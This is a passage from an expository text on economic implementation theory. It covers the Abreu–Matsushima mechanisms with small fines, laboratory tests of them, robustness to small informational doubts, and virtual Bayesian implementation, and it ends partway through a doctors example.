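Katok and colleagues compared the two mechanisms in 2000 using the same two-colour game. They scaled the payoffs to 200 points for two reds and 100 for two blues, with 10 pieces and a fine of 50. In the sequential version the players alternated, each seeing all the earlier choices, and whoever made the last choice of red paid the fine. They ran five sessions for each mechanism, with 174 subjects in total. Subjects had to pass a quiz on the rules, then played three practice rounds and 14 rounds for money against changing opponents.

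| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Predicted outcome, first paid round | 0 of 43 games | 3 of 44 games |
| Predicted outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |
| Undominated strategies | 95% | 98% |

The last row is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. In the simultaneous game, every sequence that starts with blue is undominated, and half of the 1,024 possible sequences start with blue. In the sequential game, the 98% refers to second movers, who only had to end with blue. Nearly everyone took the first step of the argument in each game, but few followed it to the end. Subjects typically started with some blues and switched to red in the simultaneous game, but tended to leave the blues until the end in the sequential game.

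The simultaneous mechanism did better on average by every measure Katok and colleagues used, but most of the differences could easily be due to chance. These results do not support Glazer and Perry's hope that people would find the sequential version easier.

### Learning, and the differences between groups

Unlike the subjects in Game I, those in the 2000 experiment moved towards the prediction. In the simultaneous version they started with three or four blues on average, as before, but by the last round most of their choices were blue. Katok and colleagues suggest that people adjust towards what would have worked against their recent opponents. A player who keeps meeting opponents who switch after four blues learns to switch after five, and once enough players do that, it pays to switch after six. The group can work through the rounds of deletion one at a time by experience, without anybody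 reasoning far ahead.

Some of the later success may be due to the larger fine and not to the splitting. Relative to the payoffs, the fine was a third larger than in the first experiment. In a game with a single piece, it would have made a player indifferent between red and blue when the opponent was equally likely to pick either colour. Sefton and Yavaş had deliberately kept their fine below that level.

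Averages also hide how much the groups differed, as the results for the last seven rounds show.

| Last seven rounds | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous: predicted outcome | 0% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 59% |
| Simultaneous: blue choices | 56% | 84% | 78% | 62% | 95% |
| Sequential: predicted outcome | 13% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 33% |
| Sequential: blue choices | 69% | 42% | 51% | 53% | 76% |

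With the same fine and the same number of pieces, the same mechanism produced the predicted outcome in more than half of the games in one group and in none of the games in two others. Because results can vary this much between groups, the earlier experiments' single sessions are weak evidence about the effect of using more pieces. They are much better evidence that full compliance is rare among beginners, because that result recurred in every group.

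The first rounds matter more to a planner than the last, because most of the decisions in implementation theory happen only once, as when a court settles the dispute between the owner and the contractor. In the first paid round of the simultaneous game, none of the 43 pairs reached the predicted outcome, even after three practice rounds.

Playing repeatedly with the same partner might help. Katok and colleagues report that Clark and Sefton (2001) found the mechanism more successful in a repeated game than in a series of single games with changing partners. Their planner wanted the outcome that was best for both players, as in Game II. But repetition also changes the theory. Starting with red is a dominated strategy only in the final round, because in earlier rounds it may affect what the partner does later.

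Concern for the other player could produce the same behaviour as shallow reasoning. Suppose both players are about to switch at the same place in a game with 100 pieces and a fine of 5. If one of them waits one more place, that player gains 0.2 points and the other loses 4.8. A player who values the opponent's points at least a twentieth as much as their own would not wait. The laboratory games had larger pieces and a larger gain from waiting, but Katok and colleagues still list such preferences as a possible reason the mechanism failed, along with limited reasoning and doubts about other people's rationality.

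### From two colours to a full mechanism

Both experiments tested only the second half of Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, which splits a decision into pieces and applies small fines. The experimenters already knew which colour they wanted. Subjects did not report their own preferences, and there were no dictator lotteries to make such reports honest. The results therefore don't show whether anyone would tell the truth for a gain of 0.003 from a lottery. The experimenters also did not explain the logic of the mechanism to subjects, although Abreu and Matsushima had proposed doing so. Sefton and Yavaş worried that subjects might take an explanation as a hint about what the experimenter wanted them to do.

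A real implementation problem might be easier than the two-colour game, because people would settle more naturally on "tell the truth" than on "choose the colour that pays less". But it would be harder in other respects, since the laboratory sequences had at most 12 places and the general recipe requires 1,001 for the Borda example.

Misjudging the others also loses a player much more in the two-colour game than in the Borda example. A player who chooses red alone gets nothing in that piece, whereas a single liar in the Borda example loses almost nothing, because near-unanimity protects the outcome from one lie. Suppose the state is θ, where agents 2 and 3 both prefer c to the prescribed a, and agent 1 is honest. Agent 2 suspects that agent 3 might lie from the second place on, and considers lying from the third.

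If agent 3 does lie, the two agents' lies produce c in 999 of the 1,001 pieces, and agent 2 gains about 0.99. If agent 3 tells the truth, agent 2's lies change nothing and cost about 0.0025 in fines. Agent 2 therefore gains on average from lying if the chance that agent 3 will lie exceeds about 1 in 400. In the two-colour game cut into 100 pieces, that threshold was about one in three. Laboratory experiments suggest that far more than one person in 400 stops before the end of the chain.

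### Later experiments on related mechanisms

Maskin's approach did surprisingly well in the laboratory, although Abreu and Matsushima had criticised its use of integer and modulo games. Cabrales, Charness and Corchon (2003), in *An Experiment on Nash Implementation*, tested a modified version of Maskin's general mechanism on groups of three, with three outcomes, three states and three numbers to choose from. It produced the desired outcome in a large majority of cases, and did so more often when a lone dissenter had to pay a fine.

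The theory explains only part of the success, because the desired outcome often came about when the subjects were not playing a pure Nash equilibrium. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that one reason was a preference for telling the truth. If people have this preference, it would also help an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, where a lie in any single place gains very little. The two-colour experiments could not detect the preference because neither colour was a lie.

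Sequential mechanisms have done worse in experiments. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism with a buyer and a seller who both knew what a good was worth. A substantial number of subjects lied even when this information was perfect, and many of the lies came from people who were pessimistic about how rationally the other side would act. The mechanism has few stages, so even a short game can fail if its participants distrust one another's reasoning.

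People do not always follow even a single step of dominance. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) describe the experimental record of dominant strategies as varied. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so your best bid is what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Many subjects still bid something else. Some of the failures in the two-colour games may therefore come from confusion about payoffs, which would also occur in a short mechanism.

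The most encouraging results come from a two-stage mechanism that Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) designed in *Getting dynamic implementation to work* to implement any rule under complete information. Its solution concept, initial rationalizability, assumes that players believe one another to be rational at the start of the game, but not necessarily after an unexpected move. This avoids the difficulty with backward induction that Abreu and Matsushima had raised. In the laboratory, the mechanism induced truthful reports whether or not information was complete, and it produced more truthful reports and more efficient outcomes than several earlier proposals. Subjects who were given the choice were willing to use it.

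## Exact implementation with small fines

The 1992 mechanism occasionally gives the wrong outcome even if everybody follows the reasoning to the end, because the planner uses the dictator lotteries with probability ε whatever the agents report. The error would disappear if she could threaten to use them without actually doing so.

In 1994, Abreu and Matsushima proved that this is possible for a planner who can randomise and impose fines, however small the fines have to be. With complete information and three or more agents, she can exactly implement any social choice function in iteratively weakly undominated strategies. The mechanisms are finite, and the order in which one removes dominated strategies makes no difference. (With strict dominance the order never matters in a finite game, but with weak dominance it often does.)

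### Lotteries as a threat

One way to obtain the result is to make three changes to the 1992 mechanism, assuming that agents pay their fines in money:

1. The planner uses the dictator lotteries, with total probability ε, only if the agents' reports of the whole profile are not all identical.
2. Each agent also reports the preferences of one neighbour, and pays a fine φ if this differs from what the neighbour says about themselves. Agent 1 reports on agent 2, agent 2 on agent 3, and so on, with the last agent reporting on agent 1.
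3. The reports about neighbours now make up the reference profile. The first-deviator fine ξ and the tiny fines η work as before.

After these changes, what agents say about their own preferences affects only their own dictator lottery and a neighbour's fine. If the profile reports conflict, the planner may use the lottery, so honesty is strictly better. Otherwise she never uses it, and honesty makes no difference. A false report about oneself is therefore weakly but no longer strictly dominated.

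Once the first round has removed these lies, an agent who misreports a neighbour always pays the fine φ. Correcting the report could expose the agent to other fines of at most ξ + Kη, so the lie is strictly dominated if φ > ξ + Kη. The reference profile is then true, and K further rounds remove the lies from the profile reports, one place at a time. The argument is almost the same as in 1992, but telling the truth in one place may now start or end a conflict. This can lower the agent's payoff by up to εD, so ξ must exceed D/K + εD. At the end, all reports are true and identical, so the planner carries out f(θ) with certainty and nobody pays anything.

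In the 1992 mechanism, the fines had to be smaller than the gain from the lottery. Here the planner can choose the fines first and then set ε as low as she likes. If nobody in the Borda example may pay more than 0.01 in total, the planner can set φ at 0.005, ξ at 0.004, ε at 0.001, K at 1,001 and η at half a millionth. The list of reports is as long as before, but there is no longer any error. If she could impose fines of slightly more than 2D, a single piece would be enough.

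### A bad equilibrium behind a dominated message

This mechanism still has a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome, which is unavoidable because the Borda rule is not monotonic for a planner who can fine agents but not pay them. Suppose the state is θ′ but every report is the one that would be true in θ, including agent 1's report about themselves. The planner chooses a, which is agent 1's favourite. Agents 2 and 3 would prefer c, but if either of them reported θ′ in the list, the other two agents would outvote them. The dissenter would pay at least 0.004 to gain at most 0.002 from the lotteries.

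Iterated deletion rules out this equilibrium only because agent 1's report about themselves is weakly dominated. In the equilibrium itself, that report doesn't lower agent 1's payoff, so the planner has to rely on agent 1 to guard against a conflict that nobody expects.

*Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2003) uses an example to show how easily this kind of reasoning fails. Player 1 ranks three outcomes in the order c, a, b. Player 2 always ranks a first, but prefers b to c in one state (the "b state") and c to b in the other (the "c state"). The planner wants a in the b state and c in the c state. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 chooses Left or Right.

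| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | a |
| Bottom | b | c |

In the b state, the only pure equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives a. In the c state, Top and Left is still an equilibrium, but so is Bottom and Right. Left is now weakly dominated for player 2, since it does as well as Right against Top but gives b instead of c against Bottom. If players avoid weakly dominated strategies, the outcome is c, as the planner intended.

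Suppose that in the c state, player 2 thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the state is really b and that player 1 knows it. Player 1 might then choose Bottom only in the b state and Top otherwise. Against that strategy, Left is strictly better than Right, so Left is no longer dominated. The outcome (Top, Left) therefore survives, and the planner gets a when she wanted c.

The same thing happens in the Borda mechanism. If agent 1 is slightly unsure that the state is θ′, the others might disagree with each other only when the state is θ. Agent 1's report about themselves would then matter only in θ, where θ is the right report.

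### Why monotonicity comes back

Chung and Ely turned the example into a general theorem by combining it with Maskin's argument. Suppose a rule prescribes one outcome in θ and another in θ′, although nobody ranks the first outcome lower in θ′. Let m be an undominated equilibrium in θ. By Maskin's argument, m is also an equilibrium in θ′, where it gives the wrong outcome. If the mechanism implements the rule, somebody's message in m must therefore be weakly dominated in θ′.

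That message is not dominated in θ, so for every alternative message, the others could do something that would make the alternative worse in θ. But the agent may think there is a tiny chance that the state is θ and that everybody else knows it. The others might then do that thing in θ and otherwise stick to m, which would make the agent's original message the better choice. That message is therefore no longer dominated, and m remains an undominated equilibrium however small the chance. Only monotonic rules avoid this problem. The proof assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the 1994 result as "necessarily vulnerable to information perturbations" when the rule is not monotonic.

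The argument depends on agents being unsure of their own preferences. Chung and Ely also prove that if agents know their own preferences and doubt only those of others, every dominated strategy stays dominated. The problem is therefore much smaller when, say, goods are being divided among people who know what they like. The result is less reassuring for contracts. In Chung and Ely's application, a worker's effort determines an employer's future profit, on which the employer's attitude to risk depends. The worker knows slightly more than the employer about that effort, and so knows something about the employer's preferences that the employer does not.

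Sequential mechanisms have a similar weakness. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) consider a good worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. The planner wants the buyer to pay the true value and uses a mechanism of Moore and Repullo's type. A buyer who reports a high value pays 14, and one who reports a low value pays 10 unless the seller challenges the report. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and is offered the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the price and the fine, a total of 15. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

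This works when the buyer and seller both know the value. If the value is 14, a challenged buyer accepts, because a gain of 8 is better than a 50% chance of 14. The seller therefore challenges a false report, and the buyer ends up with −1 by lying instead of 0. If the value is 10, a challenged buyer refuses, because a gain of 4 is worse than a 50% chance of 10, so challenging a true report would cost the seller money.

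Suppose instead that the buyer and seller each have a private signal of the value that is almost always right, and that when the signals differ, the buyer's is much more likely to be right. A seller who expects the buyer to report honestly will take a low report as proof that the buyer saw a low signal, and so will not challenge it even after seeing a high signal. The buyer can then lie and pay 10 for a good worth 14, so no pure equilibrium has the buyer always reporting honestly.

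Small doubts can also create a bad equilibrium, as they can in any finite sequential mechanism for a non-monotonic rule. In the example, the buyer always reports a low value and the seller never challenges. A challenge could lead the buyer to believe that the seller had seen a low signal, and the buyer would then refuse to buy at 6.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, replies that people typically know their own preferences better than others do, and allows only doubts consistent with this. The restriction is reasonable, but this mechanism still fails under it, because the buyer in the example already knows more about the value than the seller does.

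The 1992 mechanism does not have this problem. In a finite mechanism, every strictly dominated message is worse by at least some fixed amount, and a sufficiently small doubt changes expected payoffs by less than that. With these mechanisms, a planner with a non-monotonic rule must therefore choose between an exact outcome and protection against small doubts.

### A shorter mechanism for monotonic rules

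Chen and colleagues accept the restriction to monotonic rules and obtain an exact and robust result. Their main theorem assumes complete information, at least two agents, and a planner who can use lotteries and payments. Under these assumptions, a finite mechanism can exactly implement a rule in Nash equilibrium, including mixed equilibria, if and only if the rule is monotonic.

Payments make the Borda rule monotonic, because agent 1 can expose a false report of θ by asking for c and some money. The buyer-seller rule remains non-monotonic. When a buyer's value rises from 10 to 14, buying at 10 becomes even more attractive to him relative to any alternative, so he has no reason to expose a false report that his value is still 10.

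Each agent reports their own type and a profile of everyone's types. The planner uses the agent's own reported type to work out whether they would want to challenge someone else's profile, and what they would ask for, so she never asks an agent to challenge anyone. She can use the following responses for agent 1 in the Borda example.

| | Somebody reports profile θ | Somebody reports profile θ′ |
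|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own report is θ | a (no challenge) | b (challenge) |
| Agent 1's own report is θ′ | c and a payment of 1.5 (challenge) | c (no challenge) |

In each column, agent 1 does best by reporting their true type.

Chen and colleagues call this a best challenge scheme and prove that one always exists. For a given profile, they pick any one suitable alternative for each type that has reason to challenge it, then give each of these types its favourite from the resulting list. Types with no reason to challenge get the prescribed outcome, which they like at least as much as anything on the list. Telling the truth is therefore always at least as good as lying, but it may not be strictly better.

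To determine the outcome, the planner draws two different agents at random, a claimant and a checker.

| What the planner finds | What she carries out |
|---|---|
| Their profiles agree, and the checker's type does not challenge them | The outcome prescribed for that profile |
| Their profiles differ, or the checker's type challenges the claimant's profile | The checker's response from the scheme, or with probability ε a dictator lottery for one of the two |
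| The claimant's profile matches no possible state | A dictator lottery for one of the two |

The built-in penalty makes every dictator lottery worse than any prescribed outcome or challenge, and ε is small enough that a justified challenge is still worthwhile. The lotteries make honesty strictly best whenever they might be used, so an agent can lie about their own type in equilibrium only if there is no chance of a conflict or challenge involving that message.

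The planner also compares the profiles of every pair of agents. If agents i and j disagree about j's type, j pays a fine larger than any difference in utility between outcomes. Agent i receives this money if i's claim matches j's report about themselves, and otherwise pays an equal fine. As in the 1994 approach, what agents say about their own types never affects their own payments.

### How the proof works

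The proof first shows that, in any Nash equilibrium, if agent j always reports their own type truthfully, then everyone else reports j's type truthfully. If j's profile also states j's type correctly, anyone else who misreports it pays the large fine, which they could avoid by telling the truth. If j's profile misstates j's type, anyone who reports it truthfully receives the fine from j, while a liar receives nothing. Telling the truth is therefore better by at least one large fine, which outweighs any effect on the outcome. Similarly, if all the others agree on a type for j, then j names the same type in their own profile to avoid a fine.

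It follows that all the profiles must agree. This is immediate if everyone reports their own type truthfully. Suppose instead that agent i sometimes lies about their own type. There can then be no chance of a conflict, so everyone else must always send the profile that i sends with this lie. If i sometimes sent a different profile, the others would face a possible conflict and would report their own types truthfully. Agent i would then have to report the others' types truthfully and give the same type for themselves as the others do. Only one profile meets both requirements, which contradicts the assumption that i sends more than one.

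Nobody can challenge the common profile either. A challenge would make every agent's report about themselves matter, so all these reports would be true. The common profile would then be true as well, but an honest agent never challenges a true profile. The planner therefore carries out the outcome for the common profile, without any payments. If this outcome were wrong, monotonicity would guarantee that some agent could gain by challenging it with a report of their true type.

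In the Borda example, suppose again that the state is θ′ but all agents make the reports that would be true in θ. Agent 1 gets a, worth 2. If agent 1 instead reported their true type and the planner drew them as the checker, they would get c and the payment, together worth almost 2.5 after allowing for the lotteries. The lie that was an equilibrium in the 1994 approach is therefore no longer one.

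### What the planner gains and gives up

Agent 1 now has four possible messages, and agents 2 and 3 have two each instead of 2¹⁰⁰¹.

| | 1992 mechanism | 1994 mechanism | 2022 mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Within ε of the rule | Exact | Exact |
| Rules covered | All | All | Monotonic rules |
| Theory of play | Iterated strict dominance | Iterated weak dominance | Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed |
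| Smallest number of agents | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fines | Small | Small | Large |
| Survives small doubts about the state | Yes | Not if the rule is non-monotonic | Yes |

The 2022 mechanism is robust to small doubts. In a finite game, if equilibria of slightly different games approach a limit as the differences vanish, that limit is an equilibrium of the original game. Every equilibrium under complete information gives the right outcome, so every equilibrium under a small enough doubt must give nearly the right outcome.

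The shorter messages also remove the need for a long chain of deletions, which people rarely followed in experiments. But Nash equilibrium requires agents to predict one another's behaviour correctly, and the proof does not show how they would do so in a single play. The 1992 mechanism needs more rounds of reasoning but does not require agents' beliefs to match in this way.

The large fines are another possible drawback, even though nobody pays them in equilibrium. With three or more agents, Chen and colleagues can make all payments arbitrarily small by using the repeated reports and small fines of the 1994 mechanism. Smaller fines again require more reports, so the planner has to choose between short messages and small payments.

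This version assumes that the whistle-blower can challenge a report with a lottery and no money. The Borda rule doesn't satisfy this condition, but the condition may be stricter than necessary. Agent 1 could challenge a report of θ by asking for a 1% chance of c, a 99% chance of a, and a payment of 0.015. This is worth 1.995 in θ and 2.005 in θ′, compared with 2 for a. The payment can therefore be as small as the planner likes, as long as it is positive.

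### Exactness without correct beliefs

A planner who wants an exact outcome without assuming either weak dominance or correct predictions would use rationalizable strategies. In a finite game, these are the strategies that survive iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Olivier Tercieux showed in *Rationalizable Implementation* (2011) that this requires a strict form of monotonicity. The whistle-blower must strictly prefer the prescribed outcome if the others are telling the truth, whereas Maskin's condition allows indifference. Strict monotonicity is also sufficient if the rule prescribes a different outcome in every state and never gives any agent their worst outcome. The Borda rule violates the last requirement because in θ it chooses a, agent 3's worst outcome.

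*Rationalizable implementation in finite mechanisms* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2021) characterises exactly what a planner can implement with lotteries and payments. The condition, Maskin monotonicity*, is stronger than Maskin's. Roughly, the planner must be able to sort the states into groups so that all states in a group have the same prescribed outcome. When the others falsely claim a state from one group, the whistle-blower's alternative must be unattractive in every state of that group, not just in the one they claimed. If every state has a different outcome, as in the Borda example, each group contains a single state and the extra requirement disappears. Like the 2022 mechanism, the paper's mechanism is finite, has short messages, still works when agents have small doubts, and involves no payments when they play as predicted.

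Without payments, the exact condition is more complicated. *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions* (Xiong 2023) gives it for three or more agents. An agent who already gets their worst outcome cannot lose anything by lying, so the planner has to ignore that agent. But which agent to ignore may depend on the state, which the planner does not know. Xiong's mechanism combines all the reports to determine whom to ignore. A planner who can impose fines can avoid this difficulty, because a fine makes any outcome worse.

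### Learning to play the mechanism

More recently, researchers have studied whether agents could reach the right outcome by trial and error. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* uses a solution concept that lets agents' messages depend on related signals, much as drivers at a crossing respond to a traffic light. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by departing from the message assigned to their signal. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so there may be more bad equilibria to eliminate. With payments, however, monotonicity is still necessary and sufficient for implementation.

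The 2022 proof does not apply directly, because it assumes that agents randomise independently. The new mechanism therefore lets the planner draw the same agent as both claimant and checker. An agent's report about themselves can then expose a lie in their own profile, and an additional fine makes such a lie unprofitable.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed how learning can lead to correlated equilibrium. If players repeat a game and shift towards choices that would have given them higher payoffs in the past, the frequencies with which they play different combinations of choices approach the set of correlated equilibria over time. In simulations of trade between a buyer and a seller, agents who followed this procedure converged to the intended outcomes without knowing each other's preferences or calculating an equilibrium.

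This suits a planner whose agents play the same game many times. It is less useful to a court settling a single dispute, because the large fines apply from the first round and the agents may pay them while they are still learning.

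## Virtual implementation when participants know different things

The agents in all the mechanisms so far know the state, so the planner can ask each of them about the others and compare the answers. This is rarely realistic outside small groups. Bidders in an auction usually don't know what the item is worth to their rivals, and the buyer of a used car knows less about its faults than the seller does. With such people, the planner can't check every report against somebody else's. She may also be unable to tell certain types apart, whatever she offers them.

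### Incentive compatibility

An agent's type, which under complete information was just their preferences, now covers everything they privately know, including their beliefs about the others. Agent i with type tᵢ assigns a probability qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) to each combination t₋ᵢ of the other agents' types. Economists call these beliefs interim, because the agent holds them after learning their own type but before learning anyone else's. An agent's utility may also depend on the other agents' types. For example, the buyer would value the car differently if they knew what the seller knows.

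Suppose the others report honestly and agent i, whose type is tᵢ, claims to be of type t′ᵢ. Under the rule f, agent i's interim expected utility is

Uᵢ(f; t′ᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(f(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ), t),

where t is the true state and the sum runs over all combinations t₋ᵢ. The rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if no type of any agent can raise this amount by claiming to be another type.

Suppose in the Borda example only agent 1 knows whether the state is θ or θ′. In θ′ agent 1 gains by claiming the state is θ, so the Borda rule is not incentive compatible. Under complete information, agents 2 and 3 could contradict the lie, but here they can't tell the states apart, so they have to send the same messages in both.

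Accepting a small error does not help. Any rule close to the Borda count gives agent 1 about 2 units in θ and about 1 in θ′, so in θ′ agent 1 would send the message they would have sent in θ. More generally, if some type gains Δ by lying under f, that type can imitate another type's messages in any mechanism that implements a rule ε-close to f. The gain is at least Δ minus an amount that vanishes with ε, so it is positive when ε is small.

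Virtual implementation does not require Maskin monotonicity, because that condition only requires somebody to have a reason to object to a lie, and a tiny change in the rule can create a tiny reason. But when an agent gains a fixed amount by lying, only a change of similar size can remove the temptation. In the example, the planner could charge agent 1 the equivalent of 1.5 units for choosing a. Agent 1 would still want a in θ, where it is worth 2 more than c, but not in θ′, where it is worth only 1 more. The charge would make honesty best, but it would also change the rule noticeably.

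### The theorem for incomplete information

Abreu and Matsushima extended their theorem to settings where participants know different things in an unpublished companion paper of 1992. *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Kunimoto and Serrano, 2010) and *Robust virtual implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) restate the result. Any rule that a finite mechanism can virtually implement in iteratively undominated strategies must be incentive compatible and satisfy a condition called measurability. Roughly, measurability requires the rule to treat two types alike if no mechanism is guaranteed to tell them apart.

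The two conditions are also sufficient if no type is totally indifferent and the planner can punish agents one at a time. For this, Abreu and Matsushima assumed a weaker form of quasi-transferability, in which each agent's good and bad lotteries may differ from state to state.

The mechanism is easiest to describe when the planner has a menu of dictator lotteries from which each type chooses a different one. Artemov and colleagues give a version in which each agent reports only their own type, K + 1 times. As before, the first report determines the dictator lottery and the other K settle the pieces of the main decision. The planner fines whoever departs earliest from their own first report. She also mixes a small share of the dictator lotteries into every piece, so that honesty is strictly better than lying when the others are honest.

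As under complete information, the fines are too small to justify a lie in the first report. Suppose deletion has also removed all lies from the pieces before piece h, and let p be the probability agent i assigns to somebody else lying in piece h. If p is zero, incentive compatibility makes honesty best. If p is positive, honesty may lower agent i's payoff from that piece by at most 2pD/K, because honesty can hurt agent i only when another agent lies. It also saves agent i the fine ξ with probability p. Honesty is therefore better if K exceeds 2D/ξ.

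Abreu and Matsushima's complete-information mechanism relied on near-unanimity to make a lone lie useless. Here incentive compatibility does that job, so the planner doesn't need a third agent. (Under certain separability conditions, Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, need only two rounds of deletion.)

### Separating types in rounds

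Measurability is defined by a procedure that sorts each agent's types into classes. At the start, all of an agent's types are in one class. The first round separates any two types that rank some pair of fixed lotteries differently. The next round uses lotteries that depend on the other agents' classes, and separates any two types that rank some pair of these differently. The new classes make more such lotteries available, so the procedure continues until a round splits no class. A rule is measurable if it never distinguishes between types that end in the same class.

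Suppose agent 1 prefers either x or y, and only agent 1 knows which. Agent 2 always prefers x and has seen a hint about agent 1's preference. Agent 2 thinks the probability that agent 1 prefers x is 80% after a strong hint and 30% after a weak one.

The first round separates agent 1's two types but not agent 2's, because agent 2 wants x after either hint. In the second round, the planner can let agent 2 choose either a coin toss between x and y or a bet that gives x if agent 1 prefers x, and y otherwise. The bet gives agent 2 an 80% chance of x after the strong hint and a 30% chance after the weak one, so agent 2 takes the bet after the strong hint and the coin toss after the weak one. Every type now has its own class, so the procedure ends.

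In a mechanism, the planner has to settle such a bet using agent 1's report, so agent 1 has some influence over agent 2's lottery. In other examples, this could tempt agent 1 to lie. The planner therefore makes the lotteries from later rounds much less likely than those from earlier ones, so that agent 1 would lose more from their own lottery by lying than they could gain by influencing agent 2's.

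The first round is often enough to separate all types. Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, use the term type diversity for environments in which no two types of any agent have the same interim preferences over fixed lotteries. Every rule is measurable in such environments. With at least three outcomes, type diversity fails only by exact coincidence. With only two, it must fail if any agent has more than two types, since an agent who isn't indifferent can only prefer one outcome or the other.

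### Two types that never separate

Serrano and Vohra examine an example by Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava that can be told as a story about doctors. Three doctors must choose treatment a or b for a patient. Each sees the result of a separate test, which independently favours b with probability 80% and a otherwise. The right treatment is the one that at least two tests favour. Each doctor gets utility 1 if the patient receives the right treatment and 0 otherwise.

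| | Always a | Always b | Majority of honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor whose test favours a | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Doctor whose test favours b | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 |

A doctor whose test favours a still prefers b, because the other two tests both favour b with probability 64%. Both types therefore rank lotteries over a and b by the probability of b, and would choose the same lottery from any menu of dictator lotteries. Because the first round doesn't separate the types, there are no new lotteries to offer in the second round, and the procedure stops.

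The planner wants to follow the majority of the tests. This rule is incentive compatible and gives every doctor the best possible result in every state, yet no finite mechanism can implement it by iterated deletion, even approximately. Suppose a doctor expects the other two to send messages that don't depend on their test results. Each message the doctor can send then leads to a fixed lottery. Both types rank fixed lotteries the same way, so they share a best reply. If all three doctors choose such replies, their messages still don't depend on their results, and the argument applies again in the next round. Some message therefore survives every round for both types, and the planner can't infer a doctor's test result from it.

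Asking the doctors for their test results and following the majority doesn't work either, because it is an equilibrium for all three always to report a result for b. This is like the unanimous lie in the Borda example.

### Bayesian equilibrium and the return of integer games

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every agent chooses a best reply given their interim beliefs and the others' strategies. *Virtual Bayesian Implementation* (Duggan, 1997) gives an example of a rule that a planner can implement exactly in Bayesian equilibrium but cannot even approximate by iterated deletion. Duggan also found that incentive compatibility is "necessary and almost sufficient" for approximate implementation in Bayesian equilibrium. This result allows infinitely many types, but it also requires incentive consistency, a condition that every rule satisfies under standard assumptions.

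Serrano and Vohra note that Duggan's theorem covers only environments that satisfy an assumption they call "best element private values". They also note that incentive consistency, like measurability, is sometimes far from necessary. In the doctors' example, only constant rules satisfy either condition, but a planner who uses Bayesian equilibrium can virtually implement every incentive compatible rule.

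Some condition is unavoidable, however. In *Some Limitations of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, Serrano and Vohra (2001) constructed an environment in which many rules are incentive compatible but only constant ones are virtually implementable. Artemov and colleagues compare this environment to a basic insurance problem, where people are unsure of each other's information but not of each other's tastes.

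Serrano and Vohra proved that, in environments without total indifference, a rule f is virtually implementable in pure Bayesian equilibrium if and only if it is incentive compatible and satisfies virtual monotonicity. This condition concerns deceptions, which are plans for each type to pretend to be some type. For every deception α that would change the outcomes of f, there must be an incentive compatible rule x and another rule y such that some type of some agent would prefer y to x if everyone followed α. No type of that agent may prefer y to x when the others are honest.

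Neither x nor y needs to resemble f. As in the complete-information proof, the planner can follow f with probability close to one and x with small probability, and let the agent ask for y instead of x.

For the doctors, x can be a rule that chooses the right treatment with probability 0.96 and the wrong one with probability 0.04, while y always chooses b. If everyone is honest, x is worth 0.96 to both types, and y is worth 0.64 to a doctor whose test favours a and 0.96 to one whose test favours b, so nobody prefers y. If everyone always reports a result for b, x gives b with probability 0.96 regardless of the tests. x is then worth only about 0.92 to a doctor whose test favours b, so that doctor would rather ask for y. Serrano and Vohra show that the same x and y expose every other deception too.

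This is consistent with the argument against finite mechanisms. When everyone reports b, a doctor whose test favours a would also ask for y, because doing so raises the doctor's expected utility from about 0.63 to 0.64. In a finite mechanism, the doctors could reach a new equilibrium where they all ask for y whatever their test results. Serrano and Vohra's mechanism prevents this by starting an integer game when two or more agents depart from the expected messages.

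In this example, the advantage of Bayesian equilibrium over iterated deletion therefore depends on integer games, which Abreu and Matsushima set out to avoid. They had proved that if best replies always exist and mixed equilibria count, measurability is also necessary for virtual implementation in Bayesian equilibrium. A planner who distrusts integer games therefore gains nothing here from the more permissive theorem. But the choice between Bayesian equilibrium and iterated deletion matters only when some types fail to separate, which is rare with three or more outcomes.

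### When the agents all want the same thing

Adding a third treatment, c, which is always worth 0, lets the planner tell the doctors' types apart. She can offer each doctor a choice between a for certain and a lottery that gives b with probability 0.3 and c otherwise. A doctor whose test favours a values a at 0.36 and the lottery at about 0.19, and so chooses a, while one whose test favours b values them at 0.04 and about 0.29, and so chooses the lottery. Type diversity now holds, so every rule is measurable.

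Abreu and Matsushima's theorem still does not apply, because the doctors have identical preferences and anything that punishes one of them punishes all three. Kunimoto and Serrano showed that a better proof could not close this gap, which had looked technical because the proof uses only tiny fines. They found a further necessary condition, restricted deception-proofness, which applies to groups whose members know that they all have the same preferences. Such a group must have no joint lie that any of its types would prefer to the truth.

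Their example raises the probability that a test favours b to 99% and uses the following rule.

| Tests that favour a | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 3 | b |
| 2 | a with probability 0.9, b with probability 0.1 |
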